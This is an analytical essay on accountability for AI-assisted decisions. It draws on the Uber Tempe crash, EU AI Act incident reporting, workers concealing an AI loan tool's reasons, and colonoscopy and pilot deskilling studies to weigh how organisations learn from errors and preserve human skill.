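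The scheme therefore works mainly for near misses. A similar scheme at the hospital would bring in reports of bleeds that the software missed but the radiologist caught. It would not protect her after the man's injury, when she has the most to fear.

Under an international convention, the sole purpose of an aviation accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the United States, and the law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove their case with other evidence.

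Just culture governs how an employer treats staff involved in a failure. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* defines it as a culture in which staff are not punished for actions that fit their experience and training, but gross negligence and destructive acts are not excused. Managers applying it often sort conduct into human error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness. A radiologist who looks carefully but overlooks a faint bleed has made a human error. If she skips some images because everyone on the night shift does, that is at-risk behaviour, and the hospital should ask why the whole shift does it. If she signs reports without opening the scans, she is reckless.

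Sorting real cases is harder, because people judge the same conduct more severely when the outcome is worse. A hospital could reduce this bias by having someone classify the radiologist's conduct before learning what happened to the patient.

Air France and KLM follow these principles when they convene panels of specialists after automation failures, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The magazine credits the approach with making flying safer. Aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much the panels contributed.

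### More reports can be good news

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared drug errors in eight hospital nursing units. The units whose nurses rated their managers and teamwork most highly had higher rates of detected errors, although she had expected well-led teams to make fewer errors. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, visited the units and found that staff discussed mistakes openly in some and feared punishment in others. The more open units had more detected errors.

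Tupper's *A Harvard Professor Says High-Performing Teams Make More Mistakes* (2026) restates the finding thirty years later, but its headline describes revealing more mistakes as making more. Edmondson's own evidence is also limited, because she studied only eight units and could not count errors that nobody detected.

A hospital could mistake a low number of error reports for good performance. Planting errors would help because the hospital would know how many there are. Suppose it plants 50 scans on which the software missed a bleed. If the radiologists find 30 of these bleeds but report only 12 of the software's misses, they are noticing far more misses than they report.

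Evidence that just-culture programmes change reporting is weak. *From blame to learning* (Badran, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Cairo that trained 70 head nurses and surveyed 400 staff nurses before and after. The head nurses' average knowledge score rose from 61.0 to 88.5, and staff nurses said they were less silent and more likely to report errors. However, the study covered one hospital, had no comparison group and relied on questionnaires. Nurses may have given the answers they thought their newly trained managers wanted.

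A review of organisational change, *Defining and Measuring Organizational Transformation in Health Care*, covers an American hospital that ran a three-year safety programme. Reports and hotline calls increased, but so did the rate of serious medication events. Staff may have started reporting harm they used to hide, or patients may have been harmed more often.

*Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies published since 2021. Supportive and non-punitive responses were generally associated with less distress among the clinicians involved, which is a good reason to adopt them. But none of the studies tracked over time whether staff reported more incidents, and few looked at patient safety.

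### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not brake in time. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. According to the NTSB, she looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

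The safety investigation and the criminal case treated the parties very differently.

| Party | Safety investigation (2019) | Criminal case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vasquez | Probable cause: she did not watch the road because her phone distracted her | Charge of negligent homicide in 2020, guilty plea to endangerment in 2023, three years' supervised probation |
| Uber | Contributing causes: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, too little protection against complacency | No charge |
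| Arizona | Contributing cause: insufficient oversight of testing | No charge |

The table's middle column follows NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which also lists Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The plea and sentence come from NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and withdrew its test cars from Arizona.

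Although the investigators put Vasquez's inattention first, they addressed their recommendations to those who could make the next test safer. ISHN reports that they issued six, to the federal road safety regulator, Arizona, an association of state vehicle administrators, and Uber. They recommended, for example, that the federal regulator require companies to submit a safety plan before testing on public roads, and that it review the plan. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes the board's chairman calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

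Visual Expert, a website on human perception and error, criticises the board for blaming Vasquez as much as it did. The board accepted that people become less vigilant when they monitor automation, even for short periods, but still named her lapse as the probable cause. Under Thompson's standard for foreseeable mistakes, Uber should have planned for such lapses. Instead, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months before the crash.

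Arizona had also given itself little chance to learn from earlier warnings, such as previous crashes involving Uber's cars in Tempe. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the state's oversight committee met only twice and that officials collected no safety information from the companies.

The prosecution was defensible because watching the road was Vasquez's main task, so she was not purely a moral crumple zone. But it left her the only person with a criminal record for a failure to which Uber and the state had also contributed. Prosecutors charged her ten months after the board finished its investigation, so the charge cannot have kept her from talking to investigators. It may have made other test operators less willing to admit their own lapses, but there is no evidence either way.

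Removing a senior person does not guarantee learning either. After Boeing dismissed its chief executive over the 737 MAX crashes, its quality problems continued, and in 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew off a 737 MAX in flight.

### What companies must report about AI

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Providers normally have 15 days to report, but only 10 after a death and 2 after a serious disruption of infrastructure. They must also investigate the incident and correct the system.

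The duty to report under Article 73 was due to begin on 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and lawmakers have postponed the main rules for those until December 2027 or August 2028, so providers will probably have little to report before then. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November. According to DLA Piper, companies had complained that many terms in the definition were vague.

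*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, sets out a separate timetable for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. They report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, send updates every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Article 73 would do little for the man with the missed bleed. For medical devices it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own rules for reporting physical harm. Under either law, the company can report a missed bleed only if someone at the hospital tells the company about it. Article 73 also leaves out near misses, so a bank's supplier would not have to report a discriminatory refusal that a clerk caught before it reached the customer.

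Public databases collect some of what these duties miss. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and the OECD runs an AI Incidents Monitor that gathers cases from the news. Both depend heavily on journalists, so they over-represent dramatic failures of well-known products. A missed bleed that only a family and a hospital know about will rarely appear. The databases also don't record how often people used each system without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. News stories seldom include the software version or settings that an engineer would need to find the fault.

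### When employees hide what the AI decided

An organisation can also miss a failure because employees invent a reason for what the AI did. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, studied three workplaces where AI tools had taken over decisions that employees still had to explain.

At a large German bank, consultants could not overrule the tool that decided on loans. The brief reasons it gave for each refusal often made no sense to them. One consultant described a customer with an above-average income and no debts whom the tool had rejected for an "unstable financial situation". To protect their standing as experts, consultants hid the tool's reasons and gave customers familiar ones instead, such as a new income threshold or a bad credit history. One customer who was told he had a bad credit history knew of no debts that could explain it.

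This keeps people from learning from errors. The customer cannot correct an error in the real reason because he never hears it. The consultant learns nothing from his puzzled reaction, and the people who maintain the tool do not find out that anything looked wrong. Consultants rarely saw the same customer twice, and some customers went to another bank, according to Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), the researchers' own summary of the study.

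Seed sorters at a biotechnology company began the same way. When an AI sorting machine rejected a batch, they blamed the colour of the seeds without knowing whether colour was the reason. But they dealt with the same supply managers every week, and the managers complained that "colour" did not help them decide where to send a batch. The sorters began studying the machine's images and noticed patterns that might mean slow or uneven growth. They then ran small projects to compare those patterns with field results.

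Recruiters at a consumer goods company openly showed managers the AI's scores, because managers had never much respected the recruiters' own judgment. When managers asked whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad, the recruiters spent four months with developers designing a clearer report. Managers liked it and used it in interviews. The report explained the scores better but did not improve how candidates were selected. The recruiters could no longer see applicants' CVs, so they had little chance of noticing a good candidate whom the tool had rejected.

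Mayer and colleagues conclude that repeated contact with clients let employees learn what explanations those clients needed. But the workplaces also differed in how easily mistakes could be noticed. A mistake shows within months when seeds fail to grow, but it can go unnoticed when a lender wrongly refuses a borrower, who may never return. The researchers did not test whether people learn less when they attribute a failure to AI.

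Evidence on that point is indirect and mixed. In a Boston Consulting Group study reported by Fortune (2026), employees who worked with AI tools presented as if they were human became less diligent because they felt able to shift accountability. Someone who thinks the AI should answer for a mistake has less reason to ask what she could do differently. But Nyilasy and colleagues' participants took more of the blame when their teammate was an AI. In work described by Cambridge Judge Business School, researchers argue that criticism from a machine can motivate people to learn from their failures. In that case the AI points out a person's mistake, whereas in the loan decisions it may have made the mistake itself.

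### Whether clearer assignment restores learning

The most direct support comes from *'My Bad!' How Internal Attribution and Ambiguity of Responsibility Affect Learning* (Myers, Staats and Gino, 2014), a working paper that combines field and laboratory data. It found that when it was clearer who was responsible for a failure, people were more likely to attribute it to themselves and put more effort into improving. The findings are about individuals learning from their own failures, though, and a radiologist cannot change the software's threshold by trying harder.

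Even an individual who is clearly responsible for a failure does not always learn from it. Cardiac surgeons answer for their operations, yet KC, Staats and Gino (2012) found that they had difficulty learning from their own failures. Their colleagues' failures helped them overcome this difficulty. A hospital that keeps each error between the radiologist and her manager would lose that benefit.

Concentrating responsibility on a few people can make organisations learn less from failure. Vinit Desai studied heart bypass surgery and found that when failures were concentrated among a few people, hospitals investigated less thoroughly and made fewer of the system-wide changes they needed, as Fortune (2015) reports. Park (2023), in *Driven to Distraction*, examined accident reports from American gas pipeline operators between 2002 and 2012. After accidents that operators attributed to human error,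 later accidents of that kind fell, but accidents from other causes rose. Park attributes this to human error taking up attention that would otherwise go to other risks. By the same logic, a hospital that focuses on the radiologist's mistake might get more careful reading but overlook a fault in the software.

None of these studies tested clearer assignment of responsibility in decisions that people share with AI, so it is plausible but unproven that it would restore learning. The findings on surgery and pipelines concern assigning blame for a failure, but fixing the fourth step would mean assigning someone the duty to repair the failure's causes. The manager could be responsible for every report about the night service, including those about software he cannot change himself, by passing them to the company and demanding a reply.

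A group of hospitals could test whether it helps to make someone responsible for responding to reports. All of them would protect honest reports, and half, chosen at random, would also appoint someone who must respond to each report within a month and check the repair. After a year, the group would compare how many reported faults each half had fixed and how many bleeds its radiologists and software still missed in scans planted to test them.

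## Whether clear responsibility preserves human skill

If the brain-scan software misses a bleed, the hospital depends on a radiologist who can still find it without help. Years of working with good software could weaken that ability through disuse, which is called deskilling. Clear responsibility might prevent this, because a person who answers for the software's errors, or an employer who pays for them, has a reason to maintain the skill needed to catch them.

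### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 that the same 19 doctors performed without AI in the three months after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. In examinations with AI, the share was 25.3 per cent, also lower than before the introduction,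 although that difference could be due to chance.

Other things changed besides the software. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the heavier workload could explain the drop. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to test his explanation. The patients also differed between the two periods, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

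*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a further objection, that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with two other measures, which did not decline significantly. The study's small size weakens this objection. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell by about 20 per cent, nearly the same proportion as the main measure, but the study could not rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but the doctors found so few that the study could have missed a large drop. Budzyń and two colleagues later described the work as hypothesis-generating.

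A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI software. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With the software | Afterwards |
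| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the improvement among less experienced doctors while they had the software. But the results do not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a drop to about 23 per cent, which would be nearly as large as the Polish drop. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced group also had many more months of practice by then, and any improvement from that could have hidden a loss.

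Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive without losing any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI makes doctors less motivated, less focused and "less responsible" when they work without it. Greater accountability might quickly restore their attention, but they would need practice to rebuild a lost ability.

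Other colonoscopy studies provide evidence against a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline over three years. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report a gain among doctors who trained with AI, but their study was retrospective and included only six doctors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing. His review leaves out the Norwegian trial, which is a reason for even more caution.

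### Learning with an assistant

Experiments that randomly assign people to use AI give clearer evidence, but mostly about learning a skill rather than keeping one. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) distinguish deskilling from "never-skilling", in which a learner never acquires the skill, and "mis-skilling", in which the learner acquires a flawed version.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to solve fraction problems. In their second experiment, some of the 585 people in the final sample had a chatbot for 11 problems and then lost it without warning. They solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 77 per cent for people who had never had it. The gap was larger in the first experiment, at 57 per cent compared with 74 per cent, but its exclusion rules probably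 removed more weak participants from the group without AI.

The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent. The groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand. But people chose how to use the chatbot, and the less motivated may have been more likely to ask for answers.

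Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar pattern among 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. Those who had the assistant write code and then worked to understand it averaged 86 per cent, while those who kept asking it to fix their errors averaged 24 per cent, though only a handful followed each approach. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them.

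How people use an assistant depends partly on its design and price. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics, in which unrestricted AI harmed pupils' later unaided work, but a tutor that guided them towards the answer largely avoided the harm. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback that made people think about when to ask for help brought their unaided scores close to those of people who had never had AI, but not above them. The company that designs an assistant therefore controls part of what its users learn, and if responsibility should match control, the company should be responsible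 for that part.

### Losing what the software does not know

A second reader is most useful when she notices things the software misses. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) found in *Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?* that people who received AI advice became more accurate individually, but their answers became more alike and they contributed less knowledge that the AI lacked. In simulations based on these experiments, groups of people with AI advice did far worse than groups without it.

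Suppose three radiologists each miss 20 per cent of bleeds, and their mistakes are independent. All three will miss the same bleed less than 1 per cent of the time. If all three instead follow software that misses 10 per cent, each misses fewer bleeds than before, but all three miss the same 10 per cent.

This loss may not be permanent, since the radiologists might notice different things again without the advice. But holding each of them responsible for her own accuracy could make the loss worse, because following the software improves her score. Fügener and colleagues suggest personalising the advice, which worked well in their tests for both individuals and groups. A hospital could also reward a radiologist for what she adds to the software's estimate.

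### What practice is worth, and to whom

Suppose a professional reviews 1,000 AI decisions a year, 10 of which are wrong, and each error she misses costs €20,000. If she never works without the AI, she catches two of the errors. Regular practice without it costs €5,000 a year and lets her catch five. The three extra errors she catches save €60,000 a year.

If she bears 5 per cent of the losses and pays for the practice herself, she spends €5,000 to save €3,000, so she does not practise. Practising would save her money only if she bore more than 8.3 per cent of the losses. Her employer, which bears the other 95 per cent, would save €57,000, so it has good reason to pay for practice that she would not pay for herself.

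As in the earlier model of checking, a better AI system weakens her incentive to practise. If the system makes one error in 1,000 decisions, practice saves only €6,000 a year, and she would have to bear 83 per cent of the losses for practice to be worth its cost to her. Unlike a single check, practice helps with many later cases, some of which may occur after she has changed jobs.

### Practise, defer, insure or leave

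The employer could try to make her practise by raising her share of the losses to 10 per cent. Practice would then save her €6,000, more than it costs. But she would still miss five errors a year, which would cost her €10,000. Including the cost of practice, she would be €15,000 a year worse off than in a similar job without the penalty. Unless the employer raised her pay to match, she might leave, and the employer would lose the skill it wanted to keep.

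She could also defer to the AI, which is safer for her if people blame only wrong overrides. She then gains little from practice, however severe the penalty.

Insurance can weaken the employer's incentive in a similar way. If an insurer pays 95 per cent of every loss and charges the same premium however skilled the staff are, paying for practice saves the employer only €3,000. The insurer could restore the incentive by charging less when staff pass an unaided test. But American malpractice insurers set doctors' premiums mainly by specialty and location.

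None of the skill studies above varied who was answerable, so they cannot show which response is most common. Liu and colleagues told participants there was no penalty for wrong answers. The Polish doctors were professionally responsible for every examination, with or without AI. If the software did cause the drop in detection, that responsibility was not enough to prevent it.

Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, predicts that accountability will help preserve skill in jobs where a failure is immediately visible and catastrophic. Flying is such a job, but colonoscopy is not, because a missed adenoma may take years to become a cancer. So the Polish result does not contradict the prediction, which nobody has yet tested.

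### Who pays to train juniors

Even an employer that pays for every error may have no reason to train beginners. Suppose a bank pays a junior loan analyst €25,000 a year, and supervising her takes €10,000 of a senior colleague's time. If her routine work is worth €40,000, the bank comes out €5,000 ahead, even if she leaves as soon as she is competent. If software can later do the same work for €10,000, her work is worth only that much to the bank, and it loses €25,000 a year by training her.

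Lovett argues that professions used to renew their expertise by accident, because employers trained juniors to get routine work done, not out of duty to the profession. Once AI does that work, each employer saves money by cutting junior jobs and hiring experts whom others have trained. If all employers do this, the supply of experts slowly shrinks. Today's experts started their careers up to 20 years ago, so Lovett expects cuts that began in 2023 to cause shortages between 2030 and 2045.

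The junior could pay for her own training by accepting a lower wage, but in the example the bank would break even only if she worked for nothing. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) builds an economic model around this limit. Beginners have no savings and cannot borrow against skills they have yet to learn, so they can offer experts only their labour in return for training, and automation makes that labour less valuable. In the model, automating junior work raises output at once but can slow later growth, even if the number of junior jobs stays the same, because some beginners get weaker mentors. The effect on growth reverses if automation frees enough of the best experts' time to take on more beginners.

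The evidence that this is happening is early. Lovett cites American payroll data showing that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent, relative to other workers, between October 2022 and September 2025. In August 2026, the same researchers put the gap at 19 per cent. But Lovett cites a Danish study that found no effect on earnings or hours in the first two years of generative AI, and accepts that most professions show no measurable disruption. Job numbers also do not measure how skilled the remaining juniors become.

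Making a bank liable for today's errors gives it little reason to train junior staff, because the errors they would learn to catch will happen years from now, many of them at other banks. The employers who will benefit from the training would have to share its cost. Britain has charged large employers an apprenticeship levy since 2017. A profession could similarly charge firms that replace junior work with AI and give the money to firms that still train people.

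### Rules that keep people in practice

Airlines have dealt with this problem the longest. American regulators issued a rule in 2013 that, since 2019, has required airlines to train pilots in a simulator to fly by hand in unusual conditions, including when the airspeed readings fail, as they did on Air France Flight 447. Because the airline must provide and pay for the training, individual pilots do not have to decide whether practice is worthwhile.

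Two studies support the idea behind such rules. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who land less often, flew less precisely, and recent practice affected performance more than total experience did. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) found that 16 airline pilots could still control a simulated aircraft well by hand, but many struggled to keep track of its position or recognise a failed instrument. A radiologist's work is closer to those mental tasks than to manual control. Neither study measured whether compulsory training prevents accidents.

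For doctors, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, propose regular work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. They do not report any measured effect. If doctors practise on real patients, some of those patients may receive worse care. The Norwegian figures suggest that if less experienced doctors switched the software off for 100 of every 1,000 examinations, they would find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in about eight fewer patients. Experienced doctors got no significant benefit from the software, so their patients would probably lose little. A radiologist can avoid the problem by reading each scan first without the software and then with it, although this takes longer.

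Planted errors can also provide practice. Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and notify the screener if she misses one. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, but 30 per cent when they appeared in 1 per cent of the images. Planting errors makes errors less rare, so it might keep a reviewer more alert.

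Recertification puts the duty to preserve skill on professionals, who must periodically prove their competence. The evidence is modest. Gray and colleagues (2014) compared American internists who had to renew their certification with slightly older colleagues who did not. They found no significant difference in hospital admissions that good outpatient care can prevent, though costs grew slightly less for patients of the internists who had to renew. The renewal did not test whether doctors could work without AI. Britain's breast screening programme has more specific requirements. Readers must interpret at least 5,000 mammograms a year and take regular tests on difficult past cases.

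Learners may need a different rule, since they have no skill to maintain. Tsim and colleagues sort tasks by what the learner already knows and what AI can do. They call a task "non-negotiable" if the learner should do it with a human expert and without AI, because she would lose too much by handing it over. They have not yet tested the scheme. Tomašev and colleagues note that AI agents can also delegate work to people. A hospital could have its software send a junior radiologist some scans that the software could handle alone, because she needs the practice. Someone senior would have to choose these tasks and check the results.

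| Remedy | Who would have the duty | Who would bear the cost | Evidence of an effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Periodic unaided work | The hospital | The hospital, and patients if AI would have helped them | Recent practice helps pilots, but no trial with doctors |
| Planted errors | The hospital, with the software company supplying real misses | The hospital | Rarer targets are easier to miss, but the effect on lasting skill is unknown |
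| Recertification | The professional, under rules set by a professional body | The professional, unless the employer pays | No clear effect on preventable hospital admissions |
| Simulator training | The employer, as in aviation | The employer | Unknown for AI-assisted work |
| Developmental tasks | The senior staff who assign work | The employer, and later employers if they share the cost | None yet |

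The EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be competent could eventually give regulators a reason to ask hospitals how staff perform on tests without AI. A hospital can use such tests before regulators ask for them, and can act on a decline in skill before a patient is harmed.

### When a skill is no longer worth keeping

Van de Sande and colleagues object to the word "deskilling" and call the change "skill reallocation", because a doctor who uses software to look for polyps can give more attention to examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do next. They compare this change to what happened with calculators. They consider it unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when automation is absent or misleading.

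Preserving a skill can also do more harm than it prevents. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, while standard reading by two radiologists found 5.0. The AI-supported radiologists also did 44 per cent less reading. It would be hard to justify missing the extra cancers just to give radiologists more practice. In the example of the professional and her 1,000 decisions, practice stops being worthwhile for anyone once the AI makes fewer than about one error in 1,200 decisions.

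That calculation assumes errors occur at a steady rate. Suppose instead that the AI is almost perfect, but one year in 20 a faulty update makes it wrong in 10 per cent of cases and nobody notices until the year ends. People who had kept in practice would catch 30 more errors that year and save €600,000, an average of €30,000 a year over the 20 years. An organisation that could detect a faulty update within a day would have much less need for such practice. It might keep only a few people in practice, enough to test each new version and take over urgent cases during a failure.

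Those people would need real expertise. Lovett argues that anyone can learn to spot obvious mistakes in an AI system's output, but that finding errors that look plausible takes the deep knowledge that comes from doing the work. If AI no longer needed human oversight, he says, the problem would be the loss of jobs rather than the loss of expertise.

A hospital may reasonably decide that most of its radiologists no longer need to find faint bleeds unaided. It should then stop holding them responsible for the faint bleeds that the software misses, because they could no longer be expected to see them. The hospital and the company would have to answer for those misses instead, and a radiologist's signature should no longer imply that the radiologist had checked for faint bleeds.
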